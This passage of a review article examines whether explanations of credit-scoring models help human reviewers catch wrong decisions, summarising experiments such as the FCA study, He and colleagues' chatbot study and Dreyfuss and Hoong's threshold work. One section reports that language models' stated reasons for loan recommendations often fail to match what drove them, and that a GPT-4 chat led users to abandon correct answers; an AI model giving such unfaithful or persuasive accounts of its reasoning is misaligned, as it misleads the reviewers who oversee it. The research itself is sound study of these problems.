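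These figures are bad news for applicants who rely on such lists for advice. They are harder for a reviewer to interpret. The tests rule out changes to past records, which may contain errors, so a list that scores zero for advice may still include an incorrect entry.

The score could suit reviewers better if a bank based it on possible corrections to the applicant's file instead of changes she could make. For example, a debt-collection account might belong to someone else, or a missing card limit might be any amount above the highest balance she has owed. The bank could then compute which entries, if corrected, could reverse the refusal. If only three of 40 entries could do so, the reviewer would know which ones to check, but would still have to watch for pairs of errors that reverse the refusal only when both are corrected.

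Cheon and colleagues also found rules that look unsound. In a version of Give Me Some Credit with exact figures, the model would approve one applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 only if that income fell by at least 581. It would approve another applicant, who was using 99% of the available credit, if that share were 66% but not if it were 55%. A reviewer who saw these figures, and not just the feature names, would have good reason to distrust the model in these cases.

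### Reasons written by language models

A language model that assesses a loan application can also explain its recommendation in fluent sentences. A reviewer may find these easier to read than a chart, but they don't necessarily describe what produced the recommendation.

Two studies of language models as credit classifiers compare the reasons a model states with its SHAP values. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) treats the stated reasons as unverified claims and a mismatch with SHAP as a possible risk. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) measures the share of features on which the stated reasons and SHAP values agree, using financial data that include loan repayments. Its four models had AUCs between 0.59 and 0.67 on those loans, so their recommendations would have been of little use to a lender even if the reasons had been accurate. They were small models from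 2024, and current ones may do better.

A mismatch doesn't prove that the written reasons are wrong, because SHAP can also mislead. A more direct test is whether the reasons help someone predict what the model will do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) runs this test outside lending, with other language models making the predictions. Explanations raised the accuracy of the predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, so they do contain information about the model, but even the best ones corrected only about a third of the mistakes that the predictors made without them. Beyond a modest size, larger models didn't reliably give more faithful explanations.

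Language models can also give different answers to the same input, which *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites in arguing that the usual fidelity tests suit them badly. A single rerun with a corrected figure shows whether that figure affected a boosted-tree model's decision, but with a language model it may show only random variation. Suppose a model attributes a refusal to the applicant's short time in her job. The bank runs her application 20 times and gets 18 refusals. It then changes her time in the job to ten years and gets 17 refusals in another 20 runs. Her time in the job made little difference, however convincing the explanation was. If the second set had produced only three refusals, the stated reason would have been genuine.

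### Explaining a recommendation that is wrong

The applicant described earlier has an unreported credit limit, which makes the model calculate her card use as 80% instead of 20%. An explanation that gives high card use as the main reason for refusing her could score perfectly on every test. The model did rely on card use, repeated runs and other methods give the same reason, and lowering the figure reverses the refusal. But none of these tests checks whether the reviewer can see that the limit is missing.

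Average scores can hide failures in the files that matter most to a reviewer. If 5% of refusals result from data errors, a tool could name the wrong features in all of those and still be right about the other 95%. A bank could test for this by planting known errors in accurate files, such as a stranger's collection account or a missing card limit, and counting how often the explanation names the altered entry. It would still need a test with real reviewers to find out whether they would recognise that entry as an error.

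## Experiments on whether explanations help people spot a wrong credit decision

In the FCA experiment mentioned earlier, Belton and colleagues planted known errors in credit decisions and counted how many people caught them.

The 8,860 participants imagined that they were applying for a credit card. Each judged five decisions in random order, accepting or challenging each one. They saw the applicant's profile, the algorithm's decision and an explanation of it. The researchers told them to treat the profile as correct, warned them that the algorithm could make mistakes, and paid them for every right answer.

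Two of the decisions, an approval and a refusal, were sound. The other three were wrong refusals. In one, the algorithm used wrong data, counting a debt collection account that didn't appear in the applicant's profile. The other two, described earlier, resulted from flaws in the algorithm's rule. It refused an applicant earning £180,000 because of collection accounts alone, and refused another without considering their income of £280,000.

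Each participant saw one of four kinds of explanation throughout:

- **All the data:** every item available to the algorithm, with its source and the average for past applicants, but nothing about which items mattered.
- **Features used:** only the features behind this decision, with how much each one mattered and whether it helped or hurt.
- **Combination:** the features used, with their importance, direction, source and average.
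- **Combination and rule:** the same, plus the exact rule that the algorithm applied.

The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reproduces the messages. For the sound refusal, the list of all the data had six rows, including an income of £21,117 and card use at 96% of the limit. The explanation that covered only the features used had one row, which described the applicant's four collection accounts as the most important information and as having made approval less likely.

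The table gives the results for people who saw all the data and how many percentage points higher or lower the other groups scored. Differences of two points or more are statistically significant.

| | All the data | Features used | Combination | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged correctly, all five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Sound approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Sound refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
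| Refusal from wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Refusal based on one feature | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Refusal that ignored income | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Knew which feature mattered most | 67% | +18 | +16 | +18 |
| Felt confident about challenging a wrong decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

More than nine in ten people caught the wrong data, whichever explanation they saw. The explanations made a large difference only when the rule was faulty. The last two groups differed only in whether they saw the rule. Seeing the rule cut the share of people who challenged the refusal based on one feature from 71% to 59%, and the share who challenged the refusal that ignored income from 36% to 31%. It also made people slightly worse at catching the wrong data.

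People did learn about the algorithm from the explanations. About 85% of those who saw the features it used could name the most important one, compared with 67% of those who saw all the data. But knowing that the algorithm had decided a case based on collection accounts didn't help people judge whether that was a good basis for the decision.

People who saw the rule judged worst of all, yet 78% of them thought they had enough information, compared with 62% of those who saw all the data. A bank that chose between these explanations by asking its reviewers which one informed them best could easily pick the one that made them miss the most errors.

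### Why seeing the rule made people worse

Belton and colleagues suggest two reasons for their results. One is that an error is easier to notice when there is less to read. People who saw only the features used were slightly better at catching the wrong data, perhaps because they had to compare only one or two rows with the applicant's profile instead of six. This advantage could disappear with a larger model, which might use too many features for anyone to check.

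The other possibility is that a stated rule leads people to check whether the algorithm followed it, rather than whether the rule is any good. In the refusal based on one feature, the algorithm had followed its rule. Another result fits this idea. Every message said that the tool didn't make decisions on its own, but only about 34% of people who saw the rule later identified the tool's role correctly, which was to flag risky applications for a person to review. Among those who saw all the data, 46% did. People who read a rule ending in "Accept the application" may have thought that the rule made the final decision.

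The people who saw all the data may also have done better because only they saw every applicant's income next to the average for past applicants, which the annex gives as £43,166. An income of £280,000 is more than six times that, so the comparison made the refusal look strange. The other groups saw averages only for the features the algorithm had used, which in this case didn't include income. Hiding the algorithm's workings may therefore not account for all of the advantage. The average income can't explain the harm done by the rule, because neither of the two groups compared to measure that harm saw that average. A bank could show its reviewers both the rule and the averages for facts the rule leaves out, but the experiment didn't test that.

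### How far the result applies to loan officers

The participants played applicants, who have a reason to challenge a refusal. A loan officer has less to gain from challenging one, so she might let more wrong refusals through. She would also find wrong data harder to catch. The participants only had to notice that the algorithm's figure differed from a profile the researchers had told them to trust. A loan officer often has only the credit bureau's figure, or has two figures and doesn't know which is right. The 92% is therefore probably close to the best she could do.

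The researchers decided which refusals were wrong by comparing them with their own predictions of who would miss a payment in the next 12 months. This hardly matters for refusals based on wrong data. But someone with several recent collection accounts may be a bad risk even on £180,000 a year, and a lender with different criteria might defend refusing them. If the refusal was sound, the people who accepted it after reading the rule were correct. The experiment also had only one example of each kind of error, and both examples of a flawed rule involved very high incomes. The drops of 18 and 20 points might be smaller for more ordinary applicants.

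The algorithm was a small decision tree whose rule fitted into one sentence, so the results don't show how people would respond to a scorecard or to an explanation of boosted trees. Every group saw an explanation, so the experiment also doesn't show whether any of the four explanations is better than none.

Errors were also far more common than they would be at a lender. Three of the five decisions were wrong, so someone who accepted the approval and challenged all four refusals without reading them would have scored 80%. If only one refusal in 20 were wrong, the best and worst groups would differ in overall accuracy by about one percentage point, because all the groups did well on the sound refusal. But applicants the bank had wrongly refused would still be much less likely to get a correction if its reviewers saw the rule.

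### Feature importance and predicted profits

*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) included a group that received recommendations without explanations. In this pilot study, 121 people recruited online decided whether to fund 12 peer-to-peer loans from Lending Club. For each loan, they saw a recommendation to lend or not and six facts, including the borrower's income, credit score and interest rate. Four of the 12 recommendations were wrong, two to lend and two not to lend.

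One group saw only the recommendations. Another also saw how important each feature was to the model. The third saw a prediction of how much money the lender would make or lose by following the recommendation and by rejecting it.

People followed 62.0% of the wrong recommendations with no explanation, 62.5% when they saw feature importance, and 70.9% when they saw predicted outcomes. The increase for predicted outcomes wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.14). Most of the increase came from recommendations not to lend, which people followed 80.6% of the time when they saw a predicted loss and 70.7% of the time without an explanation. Jakubik and colleagues had expected this, because people tend to weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size.

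A forecast of the lender's loss makes a recommendation more vivid, but it isn't independent evidence that the recommendation is right. Both rest on the same model's prediction about the borrower, so if that prediction is wrong, the forecast is wrong too.

The feature importance scores couldn't have helped much either, because they were global and people saw the same scores for every loan.

Final accuracy was almost the same in all three groups, between 65.5% and 66.9%. Always following the model would have given 66.7%. But neither accuracy nor the number of recommendations people follow shows whether they can tell good advice from bad. If eight of 12 recommendations are sound, someone who follows eight could be right about all 12 loans or only four, depending on which eight they follow.

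A better measure is the share of sound recommendations that people follow minus the share of wrong ones they follow. Someone who never makes a mistake scores 100, while someone who always follows the model scores zero, as does someone who tosses a coin, on average. The table gives this gap for both experiments, calculated from their published results. For the FCA experiment it covers only the refusals, since none of the approvals was wrong.

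| Experiment | Explanation | Sound advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belton and colleagues | All the data | 94% | 27% | 67 |
| Belton and colleagues | Features used | 95% | 32% | 63 |
| Belton and colleagues | Combination | 93% | 33% | 60 |
| Belton and colleagues | Combination and rule | 93% | 39% | 54 |
| Jakubik and colleagues | None | 80% | 62% | 18 |
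| Jakubik and colleagues | Feature importance | 82% | 63% | 19 |
| Jakubik and colleagues | Predicted outcomes | 84% | 71% | 13 |

The results differ much more between the two experiments than between explanations within either one. In the FCA experiment, the errors were visible in the file or at least looked odd. In the Lending Club experiment, the data for wrong recommendations may have looked just like the data for sound ones, in which case no layout could have helped people tell them apart.

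### Counterfactuals and the model's stated confidence

In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) compared four types of explanation in an experiment with 288 people. Participants practised on eight loan applications, learning the right answer after each, and then judged eight more without feedback, earning a bonus for each one they got right.

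One group had no help from a model. Another saw the model's recommendation, how confident the model was in it, and the model's accuracy of 83% on past data. The other four groups saw all of this plus one explanation:

- three similar past applications;
- a SHAP chart;
- a rule that nearly always predicted the model's answer for applications like this one;
- three counterfactuals.

Neither SHAP charts nor counterfactuals produced a statistically significant improvement in accuracy at the 0.01 threshold, which the researchers chose because they were testing several hypotheses. The p-value was 0.015 for counterfactuals and 0.035 for SHAP charts.

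In an analysis outside their main tests, Cau and Spano looked separately at right and wrong recommendations. Counterfactuals raised the log-odds of a right answer by 0.87 when the recommendation was wrong and by 0.03 when it was right. Cau and Spano suggest that counterfactuals may improve decisions overall but sometimes confuse people when the model is right. By these estimates, though, people seem to have rejected more bad advice without rejecting more good advice, which is what a reviewer needs. Another experiment would have to confirm this, because each group had only about 48 people and only three recommendations were wrong.

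The similar past applications used almost the same layout as the counterfactuals but had no measurable effect. If the benefit of counterfactuals is real, it may come from seeing how small a change would reverse the model's decision. A reviewer who learns that $200 more income would turn a refusal into an approval has a reason to treat the case as borderline.

But the participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than SHAP charts. As in the FCA experiment, the explanation people liked best wasn't the one that helped their judgement most.

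The model's stated confidence had a much clearer effect than any explanation did. The table shows how often people followed the model's recommendations, averaged over the five groups that received them.

| Model's stated confidence | Sound advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| High | 88% | 79% |
| Low | 57% | 72% |

Overall, people followed 77% of the wrong recommendations but only 69% of the correct ones. They made the right decision about 52% of the time, whereas they would have been right 62.5% of the time if they had always followed the model.

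The choice of applications partly explains this result. Cau and Spano included more errors than the model usually made so that they could study over-reliance. Half of the high-confidence recommendations were wrong, while three of the four low-confidence ones were right, so anyone who relied on the confidence scores would do badly. Relying on them would help at a bank whose scores were well calibrated, meaning that recommendations with 80% confidence were right about 80% of the time. The bank would have to check the calibration before showing the scores to reviewers, because people clearly act on them.

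### Asking a chatbot to explain the decision

A reviewer who doesn't understand a chart could ask a chatbot about it. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people and the public loan data that Cau and Spano used. Each participant judged ten applications, each described by 11 facts. They first decided alone, then saw the model's recommendation and could change their minds. The model was right on seven of the ten.

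A control group saw only the recommendation. A second group also had a dashboard with five tools:

- a plot of how one feature affects predictions in general;
- a SHAP chart;
- the nearest counterfactual;
- a form for changing any value and running the model again;
- the path through a decision tree.

Three more groups got the same tools through a chat window. The first chatbot followed a script and offered buttons to click. The second followed a similar script but also asked people to compare the model's reasons with the three features that had mattered most to them. The third ran on OpenAI's language model GPT-4 and answered questions people typed in their own words.

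The table separates disagreements in which the person's first answer was right, so she should have kept it, from those in which the model was right, so she should have switched.

| Group | Kept a right answer | Switched to right advice | Final accuracy | Average minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 57% | 35% | 62% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 29% | 50% | 65% | 34 |
| Scripted chat | 23% | 60% | 67% | 52 |
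| Scripted chat about own reasons | 26% | 52% | 64% | 45 |
| Language model chat | 11% | 48% | 63% | 62 |

Every kind of explanation made people much more likely to give up a right answer when the model disagreed. With the language model, they kept only 11% of those answers, significantly fewer than with the dashboard. The explanations also seemed to help people accept good advice, although this effect was statistically significant only for the scripted chat. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and the groups didn't differ significantly in accuracy. Always following the model would have been 70% accurate, better than any group's average.

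The explanations therefore worked mainly by persuading people. If they had helped people tell good advice from bad, the figures in both of the first two columns would have risen. People who used the dashboard or the scripted chats also rated the model as more understandable and predictable than the control group did. He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people overestimate how well they understand something because they have seen an explanation of it.

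The people who used the language model agreed with 89% of its recommendations, but the features they named as most important to their own decisions matched the model's SHAP ranking less closely than those named by the other groups given explanations. They seem to have accepted its recommendations without adopting its reasons. Prompting people to compare their own reasons with the model's made no significant difference either.

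He and colleagues added the language model group as a follow-up, after registering their plans for the other four groups. Newer models might give more accurate explanations or express uncertainty better, but they might also be more persuasive. A bank testing a chatbot should count how often its reviewers abandon a correct answer, because this could become more common even while user satisfaction and average accuracy look fine.

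The dashboard and chats also let people rerun the model with different values. This is most useful when a reviewer has a corrected figure to enter, but these participants had no corrected figures and could only try made-up values.

### Earlier experiments on loans and apartment prices

Several of these designs build on Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019). Green and Chen argued that decisions made with an algorithm's help should be accurate, reliable and fair, and tested whether people met those standards in online experiments on lending and pretrial release. They concluded that researchers must study how people use a model as well as test the model itself. The study by He and colleagues used a setup similar to one of theirs, in which people decide before seeing the advice. Jakubik and colleagues cite Green and Chen among several works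 showing that explanations don't necessarily improve decisions.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) made the most direct comparison between readable models and black boxes. In its four experiments, 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model. Some used a model with two features (number of bathrooms and floor area), while others used one with eight. Half of each group saw the model's equation, including the weight given to each feature, and the other half saw only its prediction.

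All the models made the same predictions, rounded for display, about the same apartments. Everyone could see all eight facts about each apartment, including those the smaller model didn't use. Any difference in people's estimates therefore had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group that worked without a model. They practised on 10 apartments and then estimated the prices of 12 more. The last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's price predictions for them were far too high. Participants who noticed the odd layout could lower their own estimates.

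People who saw the two-feature equation were best at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it better. But they didn't follow its good predictions any more closely than people who saw a black box with eight features. People who saw either equation were worse at correcting the model's mistakes on the two unusual apartments.

The later experiments tested possible reasons for this. Lowering the prices to typical US levels gave much the same results, so unfamiliar prices weren't the cause. When people had to make their own estimate before seeing the model's, those who saw an equation became better at correcting the model's mistakes. When the researchers added a note pointing out that an apartment had an unusual layout, the harm from seeing the equation almost disappeared.

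Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the equation probably distracted people from the apartment. People who saw the eight-feature equation, which contained the most information, did worst on several measures. This supports using short readable models over long ones, but it is evidence against the idea that people will notice a model's mistakes just because they can read the model.

A scorecard could distract a loan officer in the same way. While adding up the points, she might not notice that an applicant reports both a full-time salary and a full-time university course. A bank could use software to flag unusual combinations like this before she reads the score, without having to explain the model.

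### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between these experiments comes from the different kinds of error they used. In the FCA experiment, people caught wrong data easily because they could compare two figures. They had more trouble spotting a flawed rule, although refusing someone who earned £280,000 at least looked strange. In the loan experiments that used public data, a recommendation counted as wrong if it disagreed with an outcome in the dataset or with the researchers' estimate, and the application did not necessarily contain any sign of the error. This fits Fok and Weld's argument, described earlier, that explanations help when they let people check the answer.

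This may also explain why making people decide first helped with the apartments but not in He and colleagues' experiment. Someone who studies an apartment before seeing the model's estimate will probably notice that it has more bathrooms than bedrooms, and can point to that when she disagrees with the model. If she has approved a loan on a general impression, she has no such specific reason, so a detailed explanation of why the model disagrees can easily change her mind. The same seems to hold at work. According to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), when evaluators at a lender overrode an algorithm, they improved on it mainly where they had noticed that it contradicted itself.

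The experiments also had conflicting results on whether explaining a model's reasons increases over-reliance. Showing feature importance made no difference in Jakubik and colleagues' pilot, whereas all four ways of presenting explanations increased over-reliance in He and colleagues' experiment. Jakubik and colleagues' participants saw the same scores each time and could ignore them. Participants in He and colleagues' experiment had to open at least two explanations of each recommendation, and many spent twice as long on the task as the control group. Busy reviewers at a bank might look at explanations less closely, or not at all, so the effect could be weaker there.

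The way participants were paid doesn't seem to explain why seeing more of a model made them worse at catching some of its mistakes. The FCA researchers paid for right answers, while Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid a flat $2.50 in their first experiment, and both found this effect. But the payments were small. Jakubik and colleagues offered four cents for each right decision, and participants lost no more for a wrong approval than for a wrong refusal. A loan officer who is held responsible for defaults might override fewer refusals and check approvals more carefully.

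Most participants also had little experience of lending. Cau and Spano's participants rated their familiarity with loan approval at 1.8 out of 5 on average. An experienced officer would know the typical income without seeing the average, and might recognise a rule that had failed before. But she might also have seen the model get hundreds of files right and question the next one less readily.

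## How much to show a decision-maker, and whether they choose to look

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers showed people an explanation or required them to open one. But a loan officer whose screen shows a risk score and a "reasons" button can decide on an application without pressing it. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, gave people acting as loan officers a similar choice, and many preferred not to see the explanation.

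### Choosing not to know why

*Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment in which Chan recruited 2,512 people online to review pairs of real requests to a private US lender for $10,000 loans. The requests came from unemployed people who needed money for living expenses. In each pair, a model put one borrower's default risk below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could follow the model and fund only the safer borrower, or override it and fund both. One group earned a larger bonus if the loans were repaid, while the other group's pay didn't depend on repayment.

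In one study, some participants always saw an explanation, some never did, and the rest could choose. The study's registered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), describes three versions of the explanation: a vague account of how a neural network predicts risk, the same account with a SHAP breakdown of the borrower's finances, and a version that also included race and gender in the breakdown.

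In the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% of participants chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than the others to ask for the scores and to skip the explanation. When the researchers hinted that the model might use demographic information, this group skipped the explanation about 10 percentage points more often than the others.

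Chan calls this willful ignorance. Someone who learns that the model penalised a borrower for race has to choose between a bonus and their conscience, and they can avoid the choice by not looking. The gap between the two pay groups almost vanished when Chan replaced race and gender with whether the borrower's phone number was odd or even, and it shrank when the hint concerned only financial factors. These results count against the simpler explanation that people paid for repayment thought the prediction told them all they needed, because they would then have skipped explanations just as often when race and gender weren't involved. Chan writes that the effect "faded" in these conditions in the 2026 abstract, but that it "disappeared" in the 2025 version quoted in *When people rely on A.I. to avoid ethical challenges* (2026), so a small gap may remain.

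Pay explains only part of why participants skipped the explanation. More than half of all participants skipped it, far more than a 10-point gap can account for. Many may have seen no use for it.

When an explanation showed that race and gender had raised a borrower's predicted risk, people became 7.4 percentage points more likely to move towards treating both borrowers equally. Altiorem's summary of the study, *Preference for explainable AI*, reports this as a 40.6% increase, which implies a rise from about 18% to about 26%. The increase remained after Chan accounted for how accurate participants thought the predictions were. Participants seem to have objected to the reason for the prediction while still believing the prediction.

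Such an override is blunt because it ignores how much race changed the score. Suppose the model puts a borrower's risk of default at 92%, and the explanation shows that her race added to it. Without race, the risk might be 85% or it might be 8%. Refusing the loan may still be right at 85%, even though the model's rule is unsound, but it is plainly wrong at 8%. The bank could find out what the risk is without race by scoring her with a version of the model that doesn't use it.

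Chan also let participants pay a little to reduce the bonuses of other people who had followed biased recommendations. Participants took 13.3% of the earnings of those whose pay depended on repayment. The penalties were 51% higher for people who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender mattered. A loan officer who chooses not to read an explanation may feel less responsible for the decision, but others may blame her more.

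### Bias that the explanation doesn't name

Chan's explanations named race and gender. A model that uses neither can still be biased through a proxy, a feature correlated with one of them, such as a postcode that reflects race. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) compared the two situations.

Participants predicted whether loan applicants would repay on time or late. The researchers took real records from the lending website Prosper and added a gender or a university to each. They trained models to be biased against women or against people who had attended women's colleges. Each participant judged ten applications with the model's prediction shown, and some also saw a chart of how much each feature contributed to it. Of these ten applicants, the model predicted that three of the five men would repay on time, but only two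 of the five women.

The charts helped people notice the bias when gender appeared as a feature, but not when the model used the applicant's university instead. A reader may see that a university counted against an applicant without realising that most of its students are women. In both cases, people who saw charts agreed more with the biased predictions, so noticing the unfairness did not by itself lead them to correct it.

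Before participants reviewed ten more applications, the researchers told them that the model favoured one group, and told some of them how closely each university was associated with gender. In the university version, people given both facts became better at recognising the unfairness and made more favourable predictions for the disadvantaged group. A chart combined with less complete information also helped participants recognise the unfairness. A bank could therefore add a sentence about the proxy to the chart rather than rely on an officer to work out the connection.

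However, more favourable predictions for women aren't necessarily better. Someone who rated every woman a little higher would narrow the gap between the groups without learning which predictions were wrong. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who thought a model unfair overrode it more often, including when this made the outcome less fair.

Seeing gender in an explanation led participants to override the model more often in Chan's experiment but to agree with it more often in Goyal and colleagues' experiment. The tasks may explain the difference. Chan's participants decided who would get money and could fund both borrowers, while Goyal and colleagues' participants had to predict repayment. A person can think it unfair to count gender and still expect the model's prediction to be right.

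### When an explanation is worth more than people think

Chan's second experiment removed the question of fairness. Participants guessed whether a past borrower had repaid a loan and could buy an explanation of the model's prediction. In the Harvard Business School AI Institute's example, the model labels a loan high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in the borrower's employment, and the explanation would show whether the gap was the reason. Participants said how much they would pay for the explanation, then learned for free that the borrower had spent those two years studying full-time for a professional certificate, and then gave a price again.

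The free fact should have made the explanation more valuable. Suppose the label is equally likely to result from the employment gap or from heavy debts. A reviewer who doesn't know the reason for the gap assumes the applicant lost her job and would refuse credit in either case. The explanation has no value to this reviewer because it can't change the decision.

Now suppose the reviewer knows about the certificate. If the gap caused the label, the applicant has an 80% chance of repaying, because the model has mistaken study for unemployment. If debts caused it, the chance is 20%. Without the explanation, the reviewer faces a 50% chance of repayment, so either decision is right half the time. With it, she approves in the first case and refuses in the second, and is right 80% of the time.

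Participants offered 25.6% less for the explanation after learning the free fact, perhaps because they felt they now knew enough. Their offers rose, by 23.7%, only when the researchers led them through the reasoning. Some of that rise could come from participants guessing that they were supposed to value the explanation, but Chan also found that explanations improved accuracy when people combined them with what they already knew.

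Loan officers with soft information are in the same position. An officer who knows why a café had a bad year gains most from learning whether last year's takings lowered its score, yet she may be the least likely to ask. The bank could prompt her with a specific question, such as "The fall in takings lowered this applicant's score. Do you know what caused it?"

### Reducing a risk score to yes or no

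A bank could also show its officers less. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) tested whether loan specialists decide better when they see only which side of a threshold a score falls on. Coarsening means replacing a continuous score with a few categories. The idea is familiar in US mortgage lending, where Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's systems sort applications into groups such as "Approve/Eligible" and "Refer".

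To find the threshold, start with someone who has only the model's probability of repayment, p. If a repaid loan earns the lender a gain and a default costs it a loss, approving is worthwhile when

p × gain − (1 − p) × loss ≥ 0

which gives

threshold = loss / (loss + gain)

If a default costs as much as a good loan earns, the threshold is 50%. If it costs five times as much, the threshold is 5/6, or about 83%.

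An officer who has also read the application may know more than the model. Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that this threshold is still close to the best one if moving it slightly has little effect on whether officers follow the message, and if the applications on which they follow it are similar, on average, to the rest. The researchers expect both conditions to hold in many settings, since few people would react differently to a threshold of 52% than to one of 50%.

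The experiment involved 149 people in the United States who had worked as loan officers, underwriters or processors for an average of 12 years. They saw simplified versions of real applications to Home Credit, a multinational lender. Each file included the applicant's income, time in the current job and three outside credit scores. After ten practice files, each person judged 50 more, ten in each of five conditions, and earned 10 cents for every correct decision. The table shows the results.

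| What the specialist saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| The model's probability of repayment | 70% |
| Whether the probability was above or below 30% | 69% |
| Whether it was above or below 50% | 74% |
| Whether it was above or below 70% | 67% |

The 50% message significantly outperformed all the other conditions, and specialists were about 7% faster with it than with the full probability. Showing the full probability was not significantly better than showing no score. Approving every applicant would have been right 66% of the time.

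Simplicity alone can't explain the improvement, because the messages at 30% and 70% were just as simple. Given how the experiment paid participants, a "yes" at 30% includes some applicants who should be refused, and a "no" at 70% includes some who should be approved.

The 50% message worked because specialists gave their own impressions too much weight. The model had already used every fact on their screens, so their impressions added no information about repayment. Suppose a specialist thinks an applicant has a 30% chance of repaying and the model says 60%. The right estimate is 60%, but if she averages the two she gets 45% and refuses. If she instead sees only "above 50%" and knows that such applicants repay 80% of the time, she averages 30% and 80%, gets 55%, and approves.

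Hiding the exact score can also do harm. If the model's score is 95% and her own estimate is 10%, she averages them to 52.5% and approves. With only the message, she averages 10% and 80%, gets 45%, and wrongly refuses. Showing only the message helps overall if the cases where it improves the decision are more common than cases like this one, as they seem to have been here. Specialists generally followed the 50% message when their own estimate was between about 40% and 90%, and most of the improvement came from approving good applicants they would otherwise have refused.

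This is evidence about reducing under-reliance. Someone who always followed the 50% message would have been right 82% of the time, so the specialists' overrides lowered their accuracy. They had no documents or soft information to help them catch the model's mistakes. An officer who discovers a new fact about an applicant needs to know whether the model's score was 51% or 95%, because the fact has to matter much more to justify an override at 95%. A bank could show the simple message first and let the officer open the exact score when the officer has something to add.

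Results may also differ by task. Dreyfuss and Hoong cite a fact-checking experiment with online participants in which coarsening the score was no better than showing it in full.

### Letting officers choose, or choosing for them

When the 149 specialists could choose their help at the end of the experiment, 69 chose the full probability, 45 a yes-or-no message and 35 no help. Among those who had scored highest with one of the three messages, half chose the full probability and only 31% chose a message. This is weak evidence that people chose badly, because with ten files in each condition, luck could easily decide which condition a person did best in.

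When specialists set their own threshold, they tended to choose one above 50%. Dreyfuss and Hoong suggest that this is because specialists are trained to pick out clearly good applicants. A high threshold would also make sense for a lender that loses more on a default than it earns on a good loan, but it was a mistake in this experiment, which paid the same for both kinds of correct decision.

Compared with showing no score, the 50% message raised accuracy by 9.5 points for male specialists and 2.6 points for female specialists, though both groups were about equally accurate without a score. Less experienced specialists were less accurate to begin with but gained more.

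Dreyfuss and Hoong therefore used each specialist's decisions to estimate which threshold would suit her best. Their model would keep 55% of specialists at the 50% threshold, give 30% of them a 70% threshold and give the other 15% a 30% threshold. They predict that this would raise accuracy by another 2.5 points, but the figure comes from simulated decisions.

In *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025) planned a second experiment to test the prediction. They would recruit 200 to 300 loan specialists, record their decisions, and give half of them personal thresholds. The others would get the general threshold or whichever display had worked best on average. The intervention was registered to end in June 2025, but neither the registration nor a seminar abstract for *Calibrated Coarsening* reports any results.

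### From an available explanation to a better decision

A bank that offers an explanation with every score may still correct few errors. Suppose that, in one month, explanations could expose 100 wrong refusals. If reviewers open the explanations for 45% of these refusals, as in Chan's experiment, they miss the other 55. If they recognise two-thirds of the 45 errors they could find, they correct 30. If the explanations also lead them to overturn 30 sound refusals, the bank makes as many mistakes as before.

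A bank can easily count how many explanations its officers open, but requiring them to open more might not help. In He and colleagues' experiment, people who had to open explanations gave up correct answers more often. Experience may not prevent this. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports on a study outside lending in which 228 experienced evaluators judged innovation proposals. The researchers found that systems that explain their reasoning may lead to worse decisions than systems that only make a recommendation.

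A bank would learn more by giving its officers the planted-error files described earlier, mixed with sound ones. For each file, it could record whether the officer opened the explanation, whether she identified any error and whether she changed the decision. If officers rarely open the explanations, the bank might look at their pay or workload. If they open the explanations but miss the errors, the display probably needs changing. If they find the errors but don't reverse the refusals, they may lack the authority or incentive to override.

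### What online participants and small bonuses can show about bank staff

Chan randomly assigned people to the two kinds of pay, so the experiment is good evidence that pay can change how willing someone is to look at an explanation. The 10-point gap is much less likely to carry over to a bank, where staff have careers, supervisors and colleagues to consider and may worry about an audit or a lawsuit. Those pressures could lead them to open explanations they would rather avoid, or make them more careful to leave no record of having seen a problem.

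Bank pay may also give loan officers different incentives. Chan rewarded participants for repayment, whereas an officer on commission gains from overturning a refusal. The officer might therefore open the explanations of refusals and ignore those of approvals, and so find more wrongful refusals than bad loans. None of these experiments tested commission.

Dreyfuss and Hoong's participants knew lending, so their results are more relevant to bank staff than results from the general public. About a quarter came from Prolific, an online recruitment site for studies, but excluding this group did not change the main results. But the participants were judging a short list of facts from an unfamiliar lender. They couldn't call the applicant, ask for a payslip or consult a colleague, and nobody would hold them responsible for a default.

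They also expected to earn only $3 to $4 in bonuses for about an hour's work, on top of a fixed payment of $16 to $40. Larger rewards might have made them try harder, but effort wouldn't necessarily have stopped them from counting the same facts twice. A specialist who studied the application more closely could have become more confident in her own impression and overridden the model more often. Only a trial inside a lender could show how officers use a score when they can check the file and must bear the consequences of the loan.

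## Evidence from working lenders

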